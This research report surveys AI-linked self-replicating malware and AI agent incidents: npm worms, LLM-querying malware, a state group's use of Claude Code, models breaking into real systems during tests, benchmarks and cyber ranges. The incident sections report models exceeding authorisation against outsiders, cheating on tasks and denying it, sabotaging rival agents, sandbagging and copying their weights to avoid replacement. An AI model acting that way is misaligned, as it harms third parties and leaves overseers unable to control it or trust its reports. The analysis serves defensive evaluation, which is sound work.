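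Removing the packages ended the worm's spread through npm, but machines kept uploading stolen data. Wiz counted over 200 new repositories in about 12 hours on 1 December. Wiz's follow-up, *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, traced over 90% of the late infections to one infected extension for a code editor. The extension store had withdrawn it on 26 November, but copies stayed on developers' machines because the store had gone back to an older version, so editors had no newer version to install. The publisher fixed this on 24 December, a day after Wiz reported it. A worm with an R below 1 can therefore still cause new infections for a month from a source that hasn't been cleaned up.

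Over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked around 1 December, a week after the outbreak peaked. In the wave of 11 May 2026, the malware deleted the victim's files if the stolen token stopped working. Victims therefore had to remove the malware before revoking the token, which left the attackers with working tokens for longer.

GitHub made the npm registry harder to abuse during 2026. GitHub says it added an optional second approval before a new version of a package goes public, and that a new version of npm runs packages' installation scripts only if the user allows them. GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages now waits three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes. The delay helps only if someone else finds the infected release first, but security companies scan new packages automatically and often find one within hours or minutes.

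The attacks continued in August 2026, when a related worm called ChainDrop infected over 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher number, perhaps because it counts every infected version of a package separately. In September, after 111 days without a sighting, a Shai-Hulud program that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

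### October and November 2026

*Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an infected release of a package for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. Researchers found it on 8 October 2026, about 11 minutes after its publication. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or 13 in 11 minutes. TanStack's most popular package has 12.7 million a week, or nearly 14,000 in 11 minutes. Assuming for illustration that one download in 100 gave the worm a new developer's publishing token, R would be about 0.13 for the first package and 140 for the second. Detection within 11 minutes could therefore stop a worm in an obscure package but be far too slow for a popular one.

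A smaller worm, testmetest, took longer to find. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that it infected 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. The security company SafeDep first found it only in accounts that the attackers controlled, and GitHub's search did not show the malicious files. Another company, JFrog, then found the victims, with activity going back to July.

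Two larger campaigns in the same weeks were apparently not worms. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that in October attackers used two GitHub accounts to add a credential-stealing file to hundreds of repositories, and that researchers found the file in tens of thousands in total. By 9 October, researchers had seen no packages infected as a result. In November, an attacker used 4,837 hijacked accounts to plant a similar program, according to the Russian article *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The attacker changed 8,093 repositories in about 40 hours, and the program ran in at least 1,806.

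Accounts hit in the October campaign were about 1,000 times as likely as others to appear in the November campaign. The security company Aikido still doesn't attribute both to the same attacker, because the tools and servers differed. Attackers can spread from account to account without a worm if they have stolen logins and an ordinary script. A worm saves them the work of starting each round, but these campaigns reached more repositories than testmetest did.

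### Signs of AI in the npm worms

In its report on the 2025 waves, Unit 42 (2025) assessed "with moderate confidence" that a language model had helped write Shai-Hulud's script, based on the comments and emojis in the code. Models often write this way, but so do some programmers. Even if Unit 42 is right, the finished worm, like WannaCry, did not use AI while spreading, because it followed the same steps on every machine without querying a model.

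Some of the 2026 versions appear to involve Claude because the attackers forged its name. They recorded changes to other people's projects under the name "claude", with an address that imitated Anthropic's GitHub app. Anyone can enter any name when recording a change, and Unit 42 treats the entries as impersonation. The name may have helped the changes pass as routine, since many developers now let Claude edit their projects.

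AI tools were also targets. Several versions stole configuration files for AI coding assistants, and the May wave infected a package from the French AI company Mistral. Testmetest used features of coding assistants that start programs automatically, so the assistant's software launched the malware, apparently without any decision by the AI model.

Shortly before Shai-Hulud, attackers who had infected packages of Nx, a tool for building software, used AI assistants already installed on victims' machines to search for valuable files. Wiz lists this attack among earlier supply-chain worms, but Unit 42 describes it as credential theft and, of the two, calls only Shai-Hulud self-replicating. Under either description, the attack doesn't meet the definition of AI-enabled self-replicating malware, because the assistants did not spread the malware.

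### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Three programs discovered in 2025 used a language model while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported one of them, LameHug, in July. An attacker posing as a ministry official had emailed it to government bodies from a hijacked account. Once a recipient opened it, the malware sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model hosted on Hugging Face, and ran the commands the model returned. These commands collected information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

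The attackers sent LameHug by email, and it did not copy itself. The model added little, since an attacker can easily write commands like these in advance. Its main benefit was probably keeping the malicious commands out of the program file, where a scanner might recognise them. But the malware needed a connection to a service whose owner could cut it off.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known ransomware powered by AI. PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, which they had uploaded during testing. PromptLock had no real victims and no means of spreading to other machines.

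PROMPTFLUX came closest to an AI-enabled worm. Google's threat-intelligence team reported in November 2025 that it tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It also contained a function for asking Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that scanners would not recognise it. If both parts had worked, PROMPTFLUX would have been the simplest kind of AI-enabled worm, which still needs a person to open each copy. But the developer had switched off the rewriting function in the sample, and Google saw no sign that PROMPTFLUX could break into a victim's machine. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

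### A mostly automated espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

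Nothing in this campaign replicated. The operators chose the targets and started the sessions Claude worked from, so a breached organisation did not become a base for a new copy of the attacker. Closing the accounts stopped the group's access to Claude. The campaign is evidence that a model can carry out most steps of a real break-in, but an agent worm must also install itself and keep running without the operators.

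Claude also made mistakes that would hinder a worm. It overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results, which nobody would do for an agent worm. Some outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems, so most of the account rests on the company's records.

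### Agents that reached real systems during tests

The incidents of 2026 involved more autonomy. Claude models broke into real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, which are security tests where an agent has to find a hidden piece of text on another machine. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

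One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's login details to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems later removed the package.

One agent's package infected 15 machines, and none of those infected any others. The package collected login details but did not publish further packages, and Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of these incidents. The 15 machines are a poor guide to how many people would install such a package, since some were automated scanners that install almost anything new.

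In another of these tests, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. The test doesn't show what share of the addresses were vulnerable, because the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real and may have seriously tried to break into only a few. Still, the model had to search much more widely than the Toronto worm, whose targets were almost all vulnerable.

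In July, Anthropic explained the break-ins mainly as an operational failure. In the tests, the models were told they had no internet access, and they appeared to believe it. Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation in a later assessment. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the company should not have relied so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

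The assessment restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the target was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

These results show that some models will attack outsiders to complete a task, which is different from trying to spread. Anthropic found no attempts to coordinate with other agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate these incidents, but its findings were not available when Anthropic published its assessment.

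The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfigured network can't explain this incident.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July was much larger. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the agents were apparently looking for the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying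 to understand how the test scored them.

The seven hundred attacking agents were already running on OpenAI's side as part of its evaluation, and then persuaded or informed one another through the board. They had not multiplied by infecting machines, and the published accounts do not seem to describe any agent installing a working copy of itself at Hugging Face. The plan to attack spread among the agents, but that would resemble a prompt worm only if the messages also made each agent pass them on.

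### Mistakes about a model's role

Investigators can easily miss a model's part in writing malware. The comments and emojis that Unit 42 used as a clue disappear when an author obfuscates the code, as the makers of the later Shai-Hulud versions did. The clue therefore works only when authors leave a model's output almost unchanged. The share of malware with such traces could fall even while more authors use models.

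The use of an AI model during an attack is easier to detect if a commercial service hosts the model. Analysts could read the requests to hosted models in the LameHug and PROMPTFLUX files, and Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do. An agent worm that ran an open-weight model on compromised machines would leave no such records with a provider. Its victims would have to find the weights or the harness on their own machines before the worm or its operator deleted them. The known cases may therefore be mostly the ones that were easiest to detect.

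Investigators can also overcount AI-enabled attacks. PromptLock was mistaken for criminal malware until its makers came forward, and the forged "claude" entries could lead an investigator to blame an AI agent for a human attacker's work. Speed is also weak evidence of AI. On 11 May 2026 the attackers released 84 infected files in six minutes, which is too fast for someone working by hand but easy for an ordinary script.

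Commercial interests can also affect these judgements. Security companies sell protection against AI-driven attacks, and an AI company that reports misuse of its model also advertises the model's capability. This is a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. For example, the LameHug file contains its requests to the model, which is stronger evidence than Unit 42's inference from writing style.

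It has also become harder to tell who is behind a worm. Unit 42 attributes the May waves to a group called TeamPCP, but the source code of one version appeared on GitHub on 12 May 2026, and anyone could copy it before GitHub removed it. Unit 42 therefore warns against attributing later attacks to the group only because the code is related. Waves that share code may have different authors, only some of whom used an AI model.

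### What the lack of reported cases shows

The incidents with Claude show that real victims can miss an AI agent's break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching about 141,000 test records after OpenAI's disclosure. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

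Larger outbreaks are harder to miss. If 1% of victims noticed the infection, recognised that a model was directing it, and reported it, investigators would hear about an outbreak of five machines only about 5% of the time, but one of 500 machines more than 99% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that no agent worm has spread to thousands of organisations, but weak evidence that nobody has released one that died out after a few machines. A large outbreak on home devices might still go unreported, because their owners seldom check them.

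The lack of cases is also weak evidence about whether such a worm would work, because attackers have had little reason to build one. The package worms and the November campaign reached thousands of projects with ordinary code. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the biggest current threat is people who use AI to improve their attacks, rather than AI systems that go rogue. Criminals can use AI this way without building a model into the malware, which avoids the slow queries and failed commands that held back the Toronto worm.

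The period of observation is also short. The open-weight models that completed the whole replication sequence in laboratory tests date from 2026, and Guan and colleagues published their worm only in June. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech told Engadget in October that he thought self-replicating models were real but still "in the future". The record up to November 2026 fits that view, but a few months without a case would not be surprising even if someone were already building such a worm.

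## How evaluators measure the distance from demonstration to threat

No worm directed by a language model seems to have spread widely in the wild, so most estimates of how far one would spread come from tests. Evaluators test models on single steps of replication, on the whole sequence from break-in to working copy, and in simulated company networks. They also watch for real attacks. The results suggest very different levels of risk, mainly because the tests differ in how much of the work they do for the model.

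### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills needed for replication separately. The tasks cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. Some involve money rather than hacking, such as passing financial services' identity checks or buying server time from a cloud provider. A model that can rent machines does not need to break into any, so RepliBench partly measures a different route to replication from a worm's.

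AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores on 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI judged models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete every step in order, undetected.

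A model that averages 60% across tasks can have a much lower chance of replicating, because replication requires it to complete every step. If four steps each succeed 60% of the time, all four succeed 13% of the time. If the rates are instead 95%, 95%, 45% and 5%, the average is still 60%, but all four succeed only 2% of the time. Since the models were weakest at the later steps, the 2% figure is probably a better guide to what models could do in 2025.

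Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but that score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would score above 50% on this measure. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a step that a worm can repeat freely, but too generous for one where failure has consequences, such as an identity check where a bank closes the account after a failed attempt.

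AISI does not seem to have published a newer score on these tasks. Models have probably become better at the later steps since then. In the Palisade runs, the rate of working copies rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of better copying. AISI's 2025 judgement is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest closed models can do now, at least against easy targets.

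### Running the whole sequence

In an end-to-end run, like those in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, a model has to get from its first look at the target to a working copy. These runs directly measure the success rate *p* in the formula for R. They also reveal problems between steps that tests of individual steps miss. For example, Qwen3.5-122B often failed to start its copying agent after a break-in.

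Researchers have to supply everything the attack sequence needs, so they usually make the test environment easy. *Compositional Threat Analysis* separates hypotheses, controlled demonstrations, weaknesses in real products, and confirmed incidents, and it does not assume that a success rate from one experiment applies in another. If every step in a chain has worked only in a laboratory, the complete chain is still hypothetical. By this standard, the Toronto worm is a controlled demonstration. The Shai-Hulud package worm is a confirmed incident, but no model directed it, so together they are not evidence of an agent worm in the wild.

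### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a network that evaluators build for attack exercises, to test whether a model can get from one starting point to an organisation's important systems. In 2025 models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three milestones in one of AISI's ranges, but seldom the other two. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

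AISI's post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and security software on the machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route through the range. The models started without a login and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

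Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, was the time of the fastest run.

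Several features made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. No security team watched it. AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they skipped part of the break-in. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

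The range also had none of the forgotten old systems or fallible users that make many real networks easier to attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it may be more secure than many live company networks. He adds that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

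AISI names three barriers that a real attacker would still face: the model's safeguards, the initial break-in, and the need to avoid or outpace defenders. The safeguards, which AISI disabled for the test, are an uncertain barrier. In its 2025 report, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this took an expert more than seven hours on one system and only ten minutes on another. Outpacing defenders looks feasible at many companies, because the median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 data went unnoticed for 14 days and this attack would take 15 hours, though so much activity might attract attention sooner.

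The test is weaker evidence about worms, because the models did not have to copy themselves. For worms, it mainly shows that the vulnerable share *v* depends on the attacker as well as on the machines. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so it would have looked safe in a test like Toronto's, yet two models got through it repeatedly. But both are closed models, so a worm that used them would depend on OpenAI's service. AISI's position at the end of 2026 is therefore that the ability to attack networks has advanced rapidly, but it does not seem to have revised its 2025 statement about replication.

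### What the tests supply and what the field supplies

The table compares three tests with the conditions a worm would meet on real systems.

| What a worm needs | Palisade | Toronto | Zero Energy | In the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target | Named in the instructions | 33 machines on one open network | One company network, with a stated goal | The worm must find its own |
| A way in | One easy flaw in each target | At least one planted weakness in almost every machine | No planted route | Many machines have none that the worm can use |
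| Credentials | Stored in the web application | A few supplied, others stored on neighbouring machines | None supplied, but extra access by mistake | Depends on what owners leave behind |
| A GPU for the model | On every target | A shared pool of 30 | Not part of the test | Uncommon |
| Absence of defenders | No defences | No defences | Security software, but no people | Ranges from no defences to a full security team |
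| A working copy | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Needed at every hop |

A worm needs one system that can do everything in the last column, so combining the best result from each row would be a mistake. The models that solved Zero Energy are not the ones that copied themselves in the Palisade study, and the Toronto worm's computing power came from outside the network it attacked.

### Converting a laboratory rate

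The rates measured by Guan and colleagues illustrate how much one of these rows, the share of machines that are vulnerable, changes the result. Their worm gained control in 44% of attempts and started a copy after 88% of those successes, so about 39% of attempts produced a copy. At that rate, a copy would need about 2.6 attempts to replace itself if every machine were vulnerable, and about 130 if only 2% were (an assumed figure).

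Over all attempts, including those that failed to identify the weakness, the rate was 32%, and the two figures become 3.1 and 156.

At the Toronto worm's pace of about 0.8 attempts per copy per day, 156 attempts would take more than six months, so R would be above 1 only if copies survived that long.

This assumes that the worm spends as long on a non-vulnerable machine as on a vulnerable one. If it gave up on non-vulnerable machines ten times as fast, a copy would replace itself in about three weeks. That is close to the 20 days that Mandiant's data imply for the average intrusion, so R would be near 1. Making every attack on a vulnerable machine succeed would help the worm less, because it would still need 50 attempts, or about two months. How quickly a worm gives up on non-vulnerable machines could therefore matter more than its success rate. No published experiment seems to measure this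 for a worm, and an experiment in which nearly every machine is vulnerable cannot measure it.

### Why results can be too high or too low

Laboratory rates overstate the risk mainly because the targets are easy. Another reason is unreported failures, since a team that publishes only its successful demonstration can make a rare event look routine. Palisade, for example, reported a single chain of three hops across four rented machines but not how many attempts failed. Outsiders can check most of Palisade's other results because it published records of its runs.

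The choice of instructions can make a measured rate too low or too high. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of their instructions, and their published rates seem to combine them. An attacker would use the version that worked best, so the combined rate may be too low for a carefully prepared worm. Reporting only the best version could make the rate too high, because that version may have done best partly by luck.

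A weak harness (the software around a model) also makes test results too low. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's harness and raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved harness also matched an earlier one's results with about 13% of the tokens. The lower token use matters more for a worm short of computing power, because if it carried over to a real attack, each copy could make nearly eight times as many attempts on the same hardware.

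Refusals also lower measured rates, though an attacker can train them out of an open-weight model. A model might do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. By late 2025, AISI had not seen models do this spontaneously, but they could do it when told to, and AISI's detection methods were less accurate on harder tasks.

Test results also go out of date quickly. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI first found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to under five months, and it says the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the older rate, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five months. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

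Safety precautions limit how realistic a test can be. AISI had given agents internet access because attackers have it, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After some agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Zero Energy sensibly ran with the internet off, but this meant the models could not look up new flaws or download tools, as a real attacker would.

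### Checking infections without trusting the agent

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most denied it when asked. A worm's logs are also weak evidence if its copies can edit them, so the Toronto researchers inspected the machines from outside as well.

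An evaluator can check a copy of the malware in three ways. The first is to send it a question to see whether its model is running, as Palisade did. The second is to switch off the machine it came from to see whether it can work alone. The third and strongest is to wait and see whether it infects another machine. In Anthropic's test with eight simulated devices, the small models that GLM-5.2 installed would have passed the first check and failed the third, because they could answer questions but not plan an attack.

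Cyber ranges avoid part of this problem by requiring an answer the model can obtain only by getting into the target system. In Zero Energy, this was a protected password record from the research network. The right answer shows that the model reached the system, but not that its route would exist elsewhere, as the router error illustrates. Evaluators therefore also need independent records of network traffic.

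### Watching for real attacks

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks ordinary but has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to log in is probably an intruder. Honeypots detect fast worms well. If there were 1,000 of them among the internet's 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, a single copy of Code Red, trying about 22,000 random addresses an hour, would hit one in about eight days. All 359,000 copies together would hit one every two seconds.

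Decoy machines work badly for detecting slow worms. If 10,000 copies of an agent worm each tried one random internet address a day, a decoy would see its first attempt after more than a year on average. An agent worm would probably run simple scans of many addresses before choosing a target, which would make it easier to notice. Decoys are also more useful inside a company, where there are far fewer addresses to choose from. In either place, decoys record attempts, so they don't show how many real machines the worm got into or how long the copies lasted.

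Threat reports count attacks that victims have noticed. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on an internet-facing application or remote-access service. An agent worm could use any of these, so the entry method does not show whether a model was involved.

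Such reports leave out most failed attacks, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They also depend on what victims recognise. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase may be real, but publicity could also have made victims quicker to suspect AI, especially after a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. ITPro and Engadget describe that attack as AI-driven, but neither calls it a worm. A planned UK law would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which should make the counts more complete.

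Field data therefore give some idea of *v* and of how long intruders last, while laboratories measure *p*. Multiplying these parts of R is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the field and laboratory data describe different attackers.

### Whether agents spread without instructions

AISI's 2025 report found no spontaneous attempts at replication, but tests are bad at detecting rare behaviour. If a model tried to replicate in one session out of 10,000, an evaluator who watched 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. At that rate, a service that handled a million sessions a day would have about 100 attempts.

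Evidence from 2026 shows that AI agents sometimes take harmful actions nobody requested, although most of these actions were not replication. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them deliberately. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

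Anthropic describes this as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". The result is good evidence that agents will write malware without being told to, but weaker evidence about worms. Anthropic's examples took place on a machine that all three agents could already use, and it does not say how many runs included self-replicating code or whether any of that code reached another machine. It also does not describe any agent copying its own model.

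Outcomes varied widely by model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no resolution. But more capable models did not consistently behave better, because the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce. The test was artificial because it gave the agents incompatible instructions, though Anthropic says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

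Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and that in ten runs agents took unrequested and unauthorised action against outsiders on the real internet. Almost all of this behaviour came from Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

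Agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate varied by model. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly half of its runs. Package worms also spread by planting code in projects that other people install, so this behaviour is closer to a worm's than the fight between Claude agents was. But the agent was trying to complete its task, and Mint does not report any attempt to make the code copy itself.

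In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same tendency with a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that are supposed to block such attacks, so the result doesn't show whether they would get past OpenAI's controls.

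In all of these tests, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It also seems possible that such a model would behave worse, because the Claude models that broke into real companies tended to conclude that the internet they saw was simulated. Propensity rates from simulations could therefore be too low or too high, and comparisons between models in the same simulation are more reliable than the rates themselves.

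Air and colleagues expect the tendency to grow. They argue that developers are training agents to pursue longer tasks, and that an agent with a long task does better if it survives, controls more resources and avoids being shut down. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. The argument is plausible, but survival helps with a task only while the agent is still working on it. An agent that stopped spreading once it finished would be less dangerous than one that pursued survival as an end in itself, and Air and colleagues concede that current systems may lack such lasting motives.

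### Replication in developers' safety policies

Large AI developers publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Under these policies, if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company must add protections or hold the model back.

According to Air and colleagues, two companies have reduced the role of replication in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for its third level of safeguards (ASL-3). In 2024 Anthropic made it a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer affects releases. Air and colleagues do not give the companies' reasons.

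The case for the change is reasonable. Copying files and starting a program do little harm by themselves. A replicating agent becomes dangerous mainly when it can also break into machines, so a threshold for hacking ability would cover most of the danger. Protecting a closed model's weights also prevents it from copying itself in full.

The case against the change is that a worm can spread without exceptional hacking skill. Guan and colleagues used a 2025 open-weight model that was not among the strongest, and their worm spread by retrying and sharing passwords. A model could therefore stay below a hacking threshold and still sustain a worm where many machines are vulnerable. Replication also makes an incident harder to stop, because the developer or the victim has to find every copy. A threshold based only on the severity of each attack would miss this.

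Both companies still study the subject. Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's replication tests in October 2026, eight months after it dropped the threshold from its policy. According to Palisade, a high score on such a test would not by itself trigger ASL-3 safeguards under the revised policy. Restoring the threshold would not affect open-weight models from other developers, which are the models a worm can carry with it.
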